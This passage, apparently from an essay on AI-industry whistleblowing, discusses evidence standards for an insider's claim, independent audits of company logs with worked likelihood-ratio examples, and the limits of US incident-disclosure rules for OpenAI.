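It is better to demand little of an insider at the stages where she can offer little than to lower the standard for belief. Lowering that standard would mean accepting Anna's claim, but also Phillips's and the company's claim about an activist network. An order to keep records needs only a specific claim. An inquiry needs a believable account of how she knows. To compel documents, a regulator needs her to say which ones matter, which an insider can often do from memory. Publishing the claim as fact or punishing someone requires much stronger evidence, but by then somebody with legal powers should have read the logs.

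An outside audit also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose a company that altered its results would hand over the log 5% of the time. An honest company might give it to a newspaper only 40% of the time, since logs can contain trade secrets or dangerous details. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.6, and raises the probability that the company altered its results from 44% to 55%. If an auditor offers to read the log in confidence, an honest company loses most of its reasons to refuse and might agree 90% of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and raises the probability from 44% to 88%.

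That works only if the auditor is truly independent of the company. Wirecard chose and paid KPMG, then misdescribed KPMG's findings. A regulator could choose the auditor, bill the company, and publish a list of what the auditor asked for and did not get. Krueger wants dozens of investigators with as much time and access as they need. Letting that many people read the details of a biological weapons test would itself be dangerous, so a smaller team with full access may be safer.

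American regulators mostly lack these powers, so for now the objection is partly right. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki, though the EU's AI Act may have. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI promised a voluntary disclosure framework, but Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project answered that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should expand existing transparency laws.

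Journalists can't force a company to release its records, but they can stop it from quietly benefiting by withholding them. If Anna's employer had a log that would settle the matter and refused to show it to anyone, the reporter should state which log it was, who asked for it, and what reason the company gave.
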